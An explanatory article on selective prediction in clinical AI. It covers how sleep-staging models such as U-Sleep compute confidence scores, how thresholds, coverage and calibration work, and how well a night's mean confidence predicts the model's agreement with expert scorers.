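# Using a model's own confidence to flag recordings it is likely to get wrong: selective prediction and confidence thresholds in clinical AI

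## What it means for a clinical model to flag its own likely errors

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model handles only some of the cases it receives and leaves the rest to a person. The model gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Whoever runs the model sets a threshold and discards answers that score below it. In medicine, a case may be a night of sleep signals, a recording of the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalogram, EEG) or the heart's (electrocardiogram, ECG), or a scan. The person is usually a technician or physician who would otherwise have read every case.

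When a sleep clinic records a patient overnight, a technician following the manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) divides the recording into about 1,000 epochs of 30 seconds each. The technician labels each epoch as wake, one of three stages of increasingly deep sleep (N1, N2, N3), or REM, the stage of vivid dreams. Software can now do this work. AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program* tests such products on real adult studies from accredited sleep centers, and one of them, EnsoSleep v8.3, holds full certification from October 2026. Someone must still decide whether a technician should check the software's labels, because checking every recording would use up much of the labor saved, while checking none would allow badly scored recordings to be used for diagnosis.

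*Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* (Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues, 2026) shows two nights staged by U-Sleep, a neural network for sleep staging. Its average confidence was 0.88 on one night and 0.64 on the other. A clinic with time to check only one would presumably pick the second, which is a sound choice only if lower confidence goes with more mistakes.

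### Agreement with an expert

A mistake, in sleep staging, is a disagreement with the expert who scored the same epoch. Counting matches is the obvious measure, but it flatters a scorer on any night that one stage dominates. If 45% of a night is N2, a program that labels every epoch N2 matches the expert 45% of the time without reading the signal at all. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

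Here pₒ is the observed share of matching epochs, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance if each scorer kept the same overall mix of stages but assigned them at random. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two scorers' shares for each stage and adding up the products. The following example uses an invented night of 1,000 epochs, 820 of which match.

| Stage | Expert's share | Model's share | Product |
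|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| N1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| N2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| N3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| REM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.024 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.301 |

That gives κ = (0.82 − 0.301) / (1 − 0.301), or about 0.74. The program that labels everything N2 gets a κ of exactly 0. The invented night's accuracy of 0.82 and κ of 0.74 happen to match the averages that Strøm and colleagues report for their two research cohorts after training U-Sleep further on patients of this kind.

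Expert scoring is an imperfect standard for judging a model's errors because experts also disagree with each other. Strøm and colleagues cite a κ of about 0.76 between human scorers for healthy adults and about 0.61 for people with Parkinson's disease, whose brain waves may slow while they are awake and whose sleep often lacks the patterns that define N2. When a second scorer, blind to the first's scores, rescored 21 nights on which the model and the first scorer had agreed poorly, the κ between the two humans was only 0.49. Some nights that a model flags as likely errors are therefore nights on which a second technician would also have disagreed with the first.

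### Confidence, threshold and coverage

For each epoch, U-Sleep outputs five numbers, one per sleep stage, that add up to 1. The model picks the stage with the largest number, and that number serves as its confidence. A hypnodensity plot shows all five numbers across the night. On an easy night, one stage is near 1 in almost every epoch, while on a hard night two or more stages split the total and the largest number may be below 0.5. Averaging the largest number from each epoch gives a confidence for the whole recording.

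The threshold is the confidence below which the clinic does not use the model's answer automatically. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the arrangement as a pair, a classifier h and a confidence score g. For an input x and a threshold τ, the system returns h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise returns nothing. To return nothing is to withhold; other authors write "reject" or "abstain". Two quantities then describe how the system performs:

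- coverage = cases answered / all cases
- selective accuracy = correct answers among the cases answered / cases answered

Suppose that on the invented night 700 epochs reach a threshold of 0.8, and 665 of those match the expert. Coverage is 70% and selective accuracy is 95%, against 82% for the night as a whole. The other 300 epochs go to the technician, although the model got 155 of them right. The method typically sends some correct answers for checking in this way. A clinic can learn very little from a selective accuracy quoted without its coverage, since a model can often reach a high figure by answering only the few easiest cases.

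### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

A model can be accurate on average and still give a confidence that is no help in finding its mistakes. Average accuracy, like a headline κ or a certificate, describes performance over a whole set of recordings. Calibration concerns the confidence figure itself: among all answers given with confidence 0.8, a calibrated model is right on 80%, and likewise at every other level. Ranking concerns only order, that is, whether right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Two invented models, both right on 80% of epochs, show how far these can come apart:

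- Model A gives confidence 0.80 on every epoch.
- Model B gives 0.99 on every epoch it gets right and 0.97 on every epoch it gets wrong.

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for selective prediction, because it gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold keeps all of its answers or none. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 0.98 withholds all of its errors and nothing else. Replacing its scores of 0.99 with 1 and 0.97 with 0 would make it perfectly calibrated and leave the same epochs above the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot prove more generally that a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change selective accuracy at any given coverage. Such a correction therefore can't make Model A useful for selective prediction. That would require a new score that uses more information about each case.

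Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, hold that an ideal confidence score only needs to rank predictions by how likely they are to be right. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, warns that even a well-chosen threshold may perform badly if the scores are poorly calibrated. Whether calibration matters depends largely on how the clinic picks the threshold. If it tests cut-offs on nights that experts have already scored and keeps the one that works, correct ranking is enough. If it sets the cut-off at 0.9 because it wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, it needs calibrated scores, and all of Model B's errors would pass that cut-off.

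Average accuracy still matters because it limits the share of cases a model can answer without error. For a model that is right on 80% of cases, that limit is 80%, however well its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

### Whole recordings and single epochs

A clinic can withhold the model's scoring for a whole night or only for the doubtful epochs. Withholding the whole night suits deciding whether a technician should open the file at all. Withholding only the doubtful epochs saves more labor but leaves gaps, which is a problem for measures such as total sleep time that need a stage for every epoch. Rabanser describes the same dilemma for other models whose outputs have many parts, such as those that label every region of an image, where refusing the whole output may be too coarse and refusing parts of it complicates both the model and its training.

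A night's average confidence can also hide a stretch where the model was unsure. If 900 epochs have confidence 0.9 and 100 have 0.4, the average is 0.85, which looks fine, though the model was close to guessing for 50 minutes. Those 50 minutes could be most of the patient's REM sleep, the stage needed to diagnose isolated REM sleep behavior disorder. People with this disorder act out their dreams, and it often precedes Parkinson's disease. Strøm and colleagues therefore relate a night's average confidence to its κ and separately drop low-confidence REM epochs. Dropping these epochs does little harm as long as about five minutes of REM remain for the physician to examine.

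A model that withholds single epochs can pick out those it is more likely to get wrong. In *DeepSleepNet-Lite* (2021), a sleep-staging model that reads one EEG channel agreed with the expert at a κ of 0.78 to 0.81 on the epochs it kept and 0.28 to 0.36 on those it withheld, depending on the test and the rule for withholding. The accuracies imply that the model withheld only about one epoch in twenty, so overall accuracy rose little, from 84.0% to 86.1% in the best case. A threshold can also raise overall accuracy while making the hardest stage, N1, less reliable. Under one of the two rules, the F1 score for N1, which combines the share of N1 epochs the model finds with the share of its N1 labels that are right, fell from 44.4 to 39.6 among the epochs kept.

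### Bad signals and unfamiliar patients

Low confidence is one reason to distrust a model's answer, but confidence may not reflect other problems, such as a loose electrode. The preprint of the Strøm study, *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), describes checks that don't use the model's confidence. The researchers counted a signal as flat if it varied by less than 10⁻⁸ volts over a 30-second window, and they marked epochs that were more than half flat as "unknown". They excluded eight recordings in which all the EEG and eye-movement channels were flat at the same time for over 10% of the recording, as well as others with too little sleep or too many unscored epochs. The agreement figures for U-Sleep describe only the recordings that remained after these exclusions. A clinic that relies on confidence alone, without first checking the signal, is using a different system from the one in the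 study.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, either because they overlap in the measurements or because the model is too simple for the task, and more training data of the same kind will not help. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from anything in the training data. This can happen because the patient is unlike anyone in that data, a sensor is broken, or the incoming data has gradually changed.

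The distinction matters in practice because most classifiers learn only to tell one answer from another, not to judge how common or strange an input is. U-Sleep's five outputs always add up to 1, so a network of this type can give "wake" a score of 0.9 even when the signal didn't come from a brain. Some designers treat low scores for every class as a sign of novelty, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that this relies on assumptions and will miss some novel cases. The dependable approach is to use a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before passing it to the classifier.

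The remedy also depends on why confidence is low. If an epoch is ambiguous, a second reader can settle it or at least record the disagreement. If an electrode was loose, the remedy is to use another channel or record another night. If the patient is unlike the training population, the high-confidence epochs are suspect too.

### Origins of the reject option

The idea began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) designed a system to recognize characters corrupted by poor printing or device noise. The design minimizes expected loss or, alternatively, makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) then derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates of the best possible system.

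Chow's solutions assume that the designer knows the underlying probabilities in full, which no clinic does. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a finite sample of labeled cases can guarantee. They adopted the term "selective classification", defined coverage and risk (the average loss on the cases answered), and listed medical diagnosis as a natural use. Their most cautious strategy answers only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. It never errs, provided one of the candidate rules is perfect. Its coverage approaches 100% as data accumulate if the list of candidates is finite, but with an infinite list, even one of simple linear classifiers, some distributions of cases can make it refuse everything. In sleep staging, no candidate rule can be perfect, because experts give different labels to the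 same epoch.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to deep neural networks in 2017. They took trained image classifiers and set a threshold on the largest output, the same quantity that U-Sleep supplies for an epoch. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the correct label was among the model's five best guesses in at least 98% of the cases it answered, at a coverage of almost 60%.

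Medicine had taken up the reject option before then. Hendrickx and colleagues found that medicine was the most frequently studied application, though they counted few practical papers in any field. Their examples include a 2009 detector of voice disorders that withheld its uncertain cases, and a 2020 breast-tumor detector whose designers set the thresholds to limit how many cases people had to read. They also include two sleep-staging systems. One, from 2008, withheld both ambiguous and novel cases, using the scoring network's own outputs. The other, from 2021, put a separate filter in front of the scorer to pick out patients who differed from the training data.

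## How a confidence score is computed for one recording

U-Sleep's confidence in an epoch comes out of the same calculation as the sleep stage. The network takes in an EEG channel and an eye-movement channel. Its early layers compress the signal, later layers expand it again, and the last ones average the result over each 30 seconds to produce a raw score for every stage. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the five raw scores into probabilities:

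pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₅)]

Here zₖ is the raw score for stage k. Taking exponentials makes every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the five results add up to 1. Only the differences between raw scores affect the probabilities, so a stage that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its probability. The table below applies the formula to two invented epochs.

| Stage | Clear epoch: raw score | Clear epoch: probability | Ambiguous epoch: raw score | Ambiguous epoch: probability |
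|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 0 | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.231 |
| N1 | 1 | 0.017 | 2.0 | 0.382 |
| N2 | 5 | 0.925 | 1.7 | 0.283 |
| N3 | 2 | 0.046 | −1.0 | 0.019 |
| REM | 0 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.085 |

The model labels the clear epoch N2. It labels the ambiguous one N1, although N2 and wake are not far behind.

### Reading confidence off the probabilities

The simplest score is the largest of the five probabilities, the softmax maximum. The margin is the gap between the largest and the second largest. Entropy uses all five and measures how evenly they share the total:

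H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

Dividing the entropy by ln 5 keeps H between 0, when one sleep stage has all the probability, and 1, when each of the five stages has a probability of 0.2. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, so *SleepTransformer* (Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) uses 1 − H as the confidence score.

| Score | Clear epoch | Ambiguous epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.925 | 0.382 |
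| Margin | 0.925 − 0.046 = 0.879 | 0.382 − 0.283 = 0.099 |
| Entropy, H | 0.3465 / 1.6094 = 0.215 | 1.3486 / 1.6094 = 0.838 |
| 1 − H | 0.785 | 0.162 |

When there are only two possible answers, such as seizure or no seizure, the three scores always rank cases in the same order, because the larger probability determines the smaller one. With five stages, the rankings can differ. Suppose the model gives N2 a probability of 0.51 in two epochs. In the first, N3 has the other 0.49, and in the second, the remaining four stages have 0.1225 each. The largest probability is the same for both epochs. The margin is higher for the second (0.39 against 0.02), while 1 − H is higher for the first (0.57 against 0.15). A clinic can use entropy if it wants to know how many stages are still possible, or the margin if it is more concerned about a close call between two.

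A threshold chosen for one score doesn't carry over to another. If a model gives an epoch a probability of 0.8 for one stage and 0.05 for each of the other four, the highest probability is 0.8 but 1 − H is only 0.52. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore keep the epoch under the first score and withhold it under the second.

On real recordings, the choice among these simple scores seems to matter little. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2023) trained U-Sleep further on recordings from Bern University Hospital and compared several scores by their AUROC. Here AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen epoch the model classified correctly has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 50% is no better than guessing. On 423 test recordings, AUROC was 76.5% for the largest probability and 76.4% for entropy. In *U-PASS*, Heremans, Seedat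 and colleagues (2023) compared seven scores, including entropy, the largest probability and scores that compare an epoch with similar ones in the training data. They used data from 45 patients over 60 with suspected sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The differences were mostly small, and the best score depended on the threshold.

### Averaging several answers

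A single run of a single network can't show whether a slightly different network would have given a different answer. An ensemble can. Developers train several networks for the same task from different random starting points, run the epoch through all M of them and average the probabilities:

p̄ = (p⁽¹⁾ + … + p⁽ᴹ⁾) / M

They can use the largest entry of p̄ as the confidence. They can also split its entropy into two parts, as Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of confidence scores for eye-disease screening:

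entropy of p̄ = average entropy of the single networks + disagreement

For example, two networks might each assign probabilities to two possible answers, with entropy scaled from 0 to 1. If both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy of their average is 1, all of it from uncertainty they share. If one gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1. But each network's own entropy is only 0.47, so the remaining 0.53 comes from disagreement. In principle, disagreement indicates a novel case and shared uncertainty indicates an ambiguous one, the two kinds that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish.

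Papers usually label shared doubt "aleatoric" and disagreement "epistemic", but they don't use the terms consistently. Heremans and colleagues classify uncertainty about epochs with features of several stages as aleatoric, whereas Bechny and colleagues classify differences between human scorers as epistemic. Readers therefore have to check which quantity each paper calculates.

When a recording has several pairs of EEG and eye-movement channels, U-Sleep runs on each pair and averages the probabilities, which takes little computation. If one pair gives N2 0.9 and another gives REM 0.9, neither stage can average much above 0.5, so the largest probability is low when the pairs disagree. The entropy score in the Bern comparison would miss this disagreement because the researchers calculated entropy for each pair before averaging. That may be one reason the entropy score trailed the largest probability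 by 1.5 to 2.3 points on recordings scored by two physicians whose work the model had not trained on.

Training five networks takes about five times as much computing as training one, but Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input many times with different units off, and average the outputs as they would for an ensemble. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) combines the two methods by running dropout passes through every member of an ensemble. A third method, test-time augmentation, keeps the network fixed and averages its outputs over randomly altered copies of the input.

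Seoni, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated calibration–uncertainty framework for improving the reliability of deep learning models*, used ten dropout passes to detect epileptic seizures in four-second pieces of EEG. They tried seven dropout rates from 1% to 50%. The entropies of right and wrong answers overlapped least at 1%, the setting closest to an ordinary single pass, while calibration was best at 30%, and they chose 10%. Withholding about a quarter of the pieces raised accuracy from 91.7% to 99.6%, or one error in about 230 pieces. However, the test set came from only two patients, and the researchers didn't try withholding the same share by the plain softmax maximum, so their result can't show that the ten passes were worth running.

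### A second network that predicts the first one's errors

Bechny and colleagues trained a separate, much smaller network to produce the confidence. Its target is the true-class probability, which is the probability that U-Sleep gave to the stage the expert chose. For the ambiguous epoch above, the target is 0.382 if the expert also scored N1 and 0.283 if the expert scored N2. For the clear epoch, the softmax maximum is 0.925 whichever stage the expert chose, but the target is 0.925 if the expert also scored N2 and 0.046 if the expert scored N3.

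This target, the true-class probability, separates right from wrong answers better than the maximum probability does. With five stages, the model's answer for an epoch must be right if the true-class probability is above 0.5, because no other stage can have a higher probability. The answer must be wrong if the true-class probability is below 0.2, because the largest of five probabilities is never that small. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the answer can be either right or wrong.

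On a new patient there is no expert label to look up, so the second network has to estimate the target. For each epoch and channel pair it receives:

- U-Sleep's probabilities, in a transformed version that needs four numbers instead of five
- a five-digit code for the stage U-Sleep chose
- five values from the layer just before the softmax

The second network reads the sequence of epochs in both directions, so its estimate for one epoch also depends on those before and after it. After training U-Sleep, the researchers recorded the probability it gave the correct sleep stage in each epoch of its training recordings, and trained the second network to predict these probabilities. On validation recordings, its estimates were off by 0.083 on average. The researchers also trained it on epochs that physicians had marked "unknown", often because an electrode had come loose, and set the target for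 these to 0. The network could therefore learn to give low confidence to some bad signals, which a softmax maximum may not do.

The extra inputs explain why the second network can reorder cases. Suppose two epochs both have N2 at 0.80, one in the middle of a long run of N2 and the other between two stretches of REM. Any rescaling of the softmax maximum turns both 0.80s into the same new number, so the two remain tied. The second network can give the isolated epoch a lower score because its neighbors make N2 less plausible. (Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all raw scores by a constant before the softmax, can shuffle cases a little when there are more than two classes, but it adds no new information about any of them.)

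In Bern the second network ranked epochs better than every simple score on all three test sets:

| Test recordings | AUROC, softmax maximum | AUROC, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 423, from the pool of more than 50 physicians used in training | 76.5% | 85.7% |
| 1,966, all scored by one physician outside that pool | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| 1,972, all scored by another physician outside that pool | 81.1% | 82.5% |

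The gain was 9.2 points on the first set but 3.2 and 1.4 on the others, mostly because the softmax maximum did better on those two. The sets in the last two rows are closer to an ordinary clinic, where one physician signs off on the scoring, and they suggest a modest benefit. The second network can also give high confidence to incorrect scoring. On the night the researchers chose as an illustration, it gave high confidence to a short stretch that U-Sleep and the physician had scored differently.

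### Whether the extra work pays

In medical imaging, more elaborate scores have often failed to beat the softmax maximum. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine scores on six image datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and ConfidNet, the image version of the second network used in Bern. None consistently beat the softmax maximum at detecting errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) also found the softmax maximum the best score overall in a large comparison that included inputs unlike the training data.

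Bernhardt and colleagues also explain that comparing an ensemble with a single network can make the ensemble's confidence score look better than it is. An ensemble is usually more accurate, so it makes fewer errors at any given coverage even if its confidence ranks those errors no better. They therefore compared scores by AUROC, which is less sensitive to the model's overall accuracy. A clinic benefits from either higher accuracy or better ranking, but higher accuracy alone does not make the confidence score better at finding mistakes.

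The November 2026 comparison by Jebeli and colleagues, which covers three diseases and more than 242,000 retinal photographs, reaches much the same conclusion with newer networks. No score was best in every test, and those that needed more computation often did no better than a single pass. The largest reported benefit came in glaucoma screening with a general-purpose image network. Averaging over 20 altered copies of each photograph lowered the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, to 0.042, compared with 0.078 for the softmax maximum and 0.106 for the spread among five ensemble members. Part of that gain may come from better answers, since the altered copies also made the network slightly better at detecting glaucoma.

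The same procedure lowered the AUROC for detecting age-related macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810 in a network trained on retinal photographs. The study also used a lighter form of ensemble, whose members differed only in the final layer. Full ensembles might do better, but they would need much more computation.

The elaborate methods do better in some studies. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain-tumor MRI, dropout entropy gave about 98% accuracy at 95% coverage in a setting where a single-pass confidence output, which takes less compute, had failed. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a 2026 conference paper on models that answer questions about medical images, reports that a small network that takes the main model's internal values as input improved AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy and needed fewer than 500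 labeled examples to adapt. The test included corrupted images and mismatched text, on which entropy was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

The small network in that paper and the second network in Bern both learned from labeled cases and used information that the final probabilities leave out. This seems more promising than rerunning the same network, though ConfidNet also uses internal values and showed no consistent advantage. Information from neighboring epochs may explain the second network's advantage in Bern, and single images have no equivalent. A clinic has good reason to start with the softmax maximum and switch to another method only if it withholds more errors at the same coverage on the clinic's own scored recordings.

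### Confidence from language models

A language model answers in text, and the way to measure its confidence depends on whether the raw scores behind each word are available. If they are, the softmax can be applied to them as before. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, gave each possible answer to a medical question a letter and applied the softmax to the letters' raw scores. Accuracy generally rose as they discarded the less confident answers. Many commercial services don't release these scores, so users have to prompt the model to state its confidence.

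The wording of a request for confidence can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had the model MedGemma sort images of bowel tissue from two test sets into nine types. When they asked for a probability for all nine types instead of the three most likely, accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points on one set and 13.4 on the other. They traced the loss to a sentence in the nine-type request that forbade commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer. When they asked for a single confidence figure, the figure separated right from wrong answers no better than chance on the first set. The entropy of the raw scores at the first word of the answer separated them best, with an AUROC of 0.72 on the first set and 0.71 on the second, against 0.59 and 0.68 for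 the three stated probabilities. Even with the better request, the model was right on only about 40% of images.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that adding an explicit option to abstain made models decline uncertain medical questions more reliably, while larger models or more advanced prompts brought little improvement.

### From epochs to a whole night

For an ECG strip or a retinal photograph, one output usually covers the whole case. A night of sleep has about 1,000 outputs, and the usual summary is the mean of the largest probabilities:

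C = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ pᵢₖ

Here N is the number of epochs and pᵢₖ is the probability of stage k in epoch i. A recording containing only the clear and ambiguous epochs above would have C = (0.925 + 0.382) / 2, or about 0.65. If the model is calibrated, it should match the expert on a fraction C of the epochs. If it is overconfident, C is too high but may still rank the recordings correctly by accuracy.

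Two other summaries can reveal low confidence in some epochs that the overall mean can hide. One is the share of epochs with confidence below a cut-off. The other is the stage-wise mean, which averages confidence separately over the epochs the model assigned to each stage. The table compares two invented nights of 1,000 epochs, each with 200 epochs labeled REM. On night A, every epoch has a confidence of 0.80. On night B, the REM epochs have a confidence of 0.48 and all the others 0.88.

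| Summary | Night A | Night B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of epochs below 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Share of epochs below 0.85 | 100% | 20% |
| Mean confidence in REM | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Mean confidence in other stages | 0.80 | 0.88 |

A threshold on the mean gives the same result for both nights, though they need different kinds of review. On night B, a technician could check only the 100 minutes labeled REM. On night A, the mild doubt is spread across the whole recording and might come from a weak signal or an unusual patient, so there is no obvious place to start. The share of doubtful epochs differs between the nights, but night B looks worse with a cut-off of 0.5 and night A looks worse with a cut-off of 0.85.

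Stage-wise means reveal the REM problem on night B, but they rely on the model's own labels. If the model had mistaken most of the REM for wake, the low confidence would lower the mean for wake, and the few epochs still labeled REM might have a high mean. The mean is also unstable for any stage with few epochs.

Typical uncertainty also differs between sleep stages. Heremans and colleagues found that it was highest in N1, lowest in wake, and higher at transitions between stages. A patient who wakes often and spends a lot of time in N1 will therefore tend to have a low mean confidence, even if the model handles each stage as well as usual. To judge whether a night is unusual for the model, a clinic would have to compare the mean confidence for each stage with typical values for that stage.

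Averaging works worst when the important event is short. An hour of EEG contains 900 four-second pieces, and a 40-second seizure fills ten of them. If confidence on those ten fell from 0.95 to 0.50, the mean for the hour would drop by only 0.005.

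## How well confidence predicts agreement with experts on a single recording

Strøm and colleagues used 339 nights staged by U-Sleep to test whether the model's mean confidence over a night predicts its agreement with the expert. Most of the nights came from patients whose sleep is unusually hard to score.

### The U-Sleep study

The researchers first trained U-Sleep on a public collection of 19,236 recordings from 12 sites, which included children, healthy adults and people with sleep apnea. The model's average κ was 0.82 on unseen nights from this collection, but only 0.66 on two research cohorts, one from Aarhus in Denmark and one from Cologne and Bonn in Germany. These cohorts included 112 people with Parkinson's disease, 138 with isolated REM sleep behavior disorder and 89 controls with neither. Most of the controls were recruited through community screening for REM sleep behavior disorder,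 and on average they had more breathing interruptions than the patients, so they were not an especially easy comparison group.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training in small steps on the new recordings. They divided the people in each cohort into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Each night's κ and confidence therefore come from a version of the model that had not trained on that person. Average κ rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Fine-tuning a separate model for each center raised it only to 0.75.

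After fine-tuning, the model's mean confidence across all nights was 0.80, close to its mean accuracy of 0.82. These averages don't show whether its confidence was higher on the nights it scored accurately.

### Expected κ at a given confidence

Across the 339 nights, R² between mean confidence and κ was 0.40. R² is the share of the variation in κ that a straight line through the points accounts for. An R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63, where 1 is a perfect straight line and 0 is no linear relationship. For REM alone, R² between the model's confidence in its REM epochs and its F1 score for REM was 0.45. In both cases, confidence leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

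Strøm and colleagues also fitted three regressions, each of which predicts a night's κ from several facts at once.

| Facts used to predict κ | Statistically significant effects on κ |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, body mass index, Parkinson's diagnosis | Age: −0.003 per year |
| The same, plus breathing interruptions per hour and REM sleep behavior disorder | Age: −0.002 per year; interruptions: −0.002 per hourly event |
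| Age, sex, body mass index, Parkinson's diagnosis, share of N1, number of stage changes, mean confidence | Confidence: +0.011 per percentage point |

When the analysis leaves out the model's confidence, expected agreement with experts (κ) is about 0.06 lower for a patient 20 years older than another. Adding confidence shrinks the age effect to −0.001 per year, which is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069). The effect probably shrinks because aging changes the EEG in ways that also lower the model's confidence. A clinic that knows the confidence therefore learns little more from the patient's age, though a small effect of age could still exist.

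The regression with confidence leaves out breathing interruptions because a person has to score them first, so it can't show whether confidence also accounts for the effect of apnea. That effect was modest, with an average κ of 0.71 in people with more than 15 interruptions per hour and 0.75 in those with fewer.

Confidence averaged 0.58 in N1 and 0.83 in wake, but neither the share of N1 nor the number of stage changes improved the prediction of agreement once mean confidence was known. Confidence was also lower in epochs with brief awakenings, called arousals. The study's preprint, *Fully-automated sleep staging*, reports a mean confidence in N3 of 0.81 in epochs without an arousal and 0.70 in epochs with one. In N1, where confidence was already low, the difference was only 0.01.

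The slope of 0.011 is close to what good calibration would produce. An accuracy of 0.82 and a κ of 0.74 imply a chance agreement, pₑ, of about 0.31. At that level, one more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01 / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.014, to κ. A slope of 0.011 therefore means each extra percentage point of confidence came with about three-quarters of a point of accuracy.

### What this means for one patient

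The slope and the two averages give a rough formula for a patient who is otherwise typical of these cohorts:

expected κ = 0.74 + 0.011 × (mean confidence in percent − 80)

Strøm and colleagues report that the full regression's predictions of a night's κ were off by 0.052 on average for nights left out of the fitting. If these errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.065, and 95% of nights should fall within 0.13 of the prediction. These last two estimates are not in the study, but the table applies them to the two illustrated nights.

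| | Low-confidence night | High-confidence night |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Expected κ | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Likely range of κ | 0.43 to 0.69 | 0.70 to 0.96 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so a clinic that has time to check only one of these nights has good reason to choose the low-confidence one. But these nights are unusually far apart. The study's figures imply that confidence varied between nights with a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points, which puts the low-confidence night about three standard deviations below the average. Most choices are closer. For nights with confidence of 0.78 and 0.82, expected κ differs by only 0.04, which is less than the average prediction error. If two nights were picked at random, the one with higher confidence would have the higher κ about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming bell-shaped distributions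 and a correlation of 0.63.

κ varied little in these cohorts, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Guessing 0.74 for every recording would miss by about 0.07 on average, again assuming a bell curve. By this estimate, the regression's average miss of 0.052 is roughly a quarter smaller. Some of that improvement may come from the other variables in the regression, because the study doesn't give the error for confidence alone.

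### A correlation is not a tested alarm

To flag poorly scored nights by the model's confidence, a clinic has to define a poorly scored night, choose a cut-off and count the results. Sensitivity is the share of poorly scored nights that are flagged, and specificity is the share of acceptably scored nights that are not. Strøm and colleagues report neither for whole nights, although they test cut-offs for single REM epochs. The preprint's supplement marks some nights as "at risk" because of age, breathing interruptions or confidence, but doesn't give the number of these that the model scored poorly.

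The reported figures give a rough idea of what such a test might find. The researchers found a κ below 0.6 on 21 of the 339 nights, about 6%. The table below assumes that confidence and κ follow bell curves, with the reported correlation between them.

| Nights flagged | Poor nights caught, of 21 | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 with the lowest confidence (10%) | 10 | 24 | 48% | 92% |
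| 102 with the lowest confidence (30%) | 17 | 85 | 81% | 73% |

On these assumptions, checking the flagged tenth of the nights would catch about half of the 21 poor ones, though most of the flagged nights would be false alarms. Checking the same number of nights at random would catch about two poor ones.

Real recordings can fall further from the line than a bell curve suggests. Strøm and colleagues describe two nights with mean confidences of 0.70 and 0.76, for which the formula above predicts κ values of 0.63 and 0.70. The actual values were only 0.26 and 0.32. An alarm set at 0.70 would have missed the second night, which had one of the worst disagreements they mention.

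The regression also covers only the two research cohorts. The study included a third set of 204 nights from a Danish sleep clinic, none of which the model had trained on. According to the preprint, κ had a standard deviation of 0.18 in that set, twice the figure for the research cohorts. A clinic therefore can't assume that predictions of κ for its own patients will be off by only 0.052.

### Other evidence from sleep recordings

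Bechny and colleagues also compared the mean confidence for each patient's night with how well U-Sleep had scored it. The confidence values came from the second network described earlier. The table shows the correlations for patients whose nights were scored by one of the two physicians outside the training pool. Patients with several diagnoses appear in more than one row.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with κ (95% interval) |
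|---|---|---|---|
| Parasomnias, such as sleepwalking | 67 | 0.81 | 0.81 (0.74–0.90) |
| Disorders of excessive sleepiness | 180 | 0.75 | 0.72 (0.66–0.82) |
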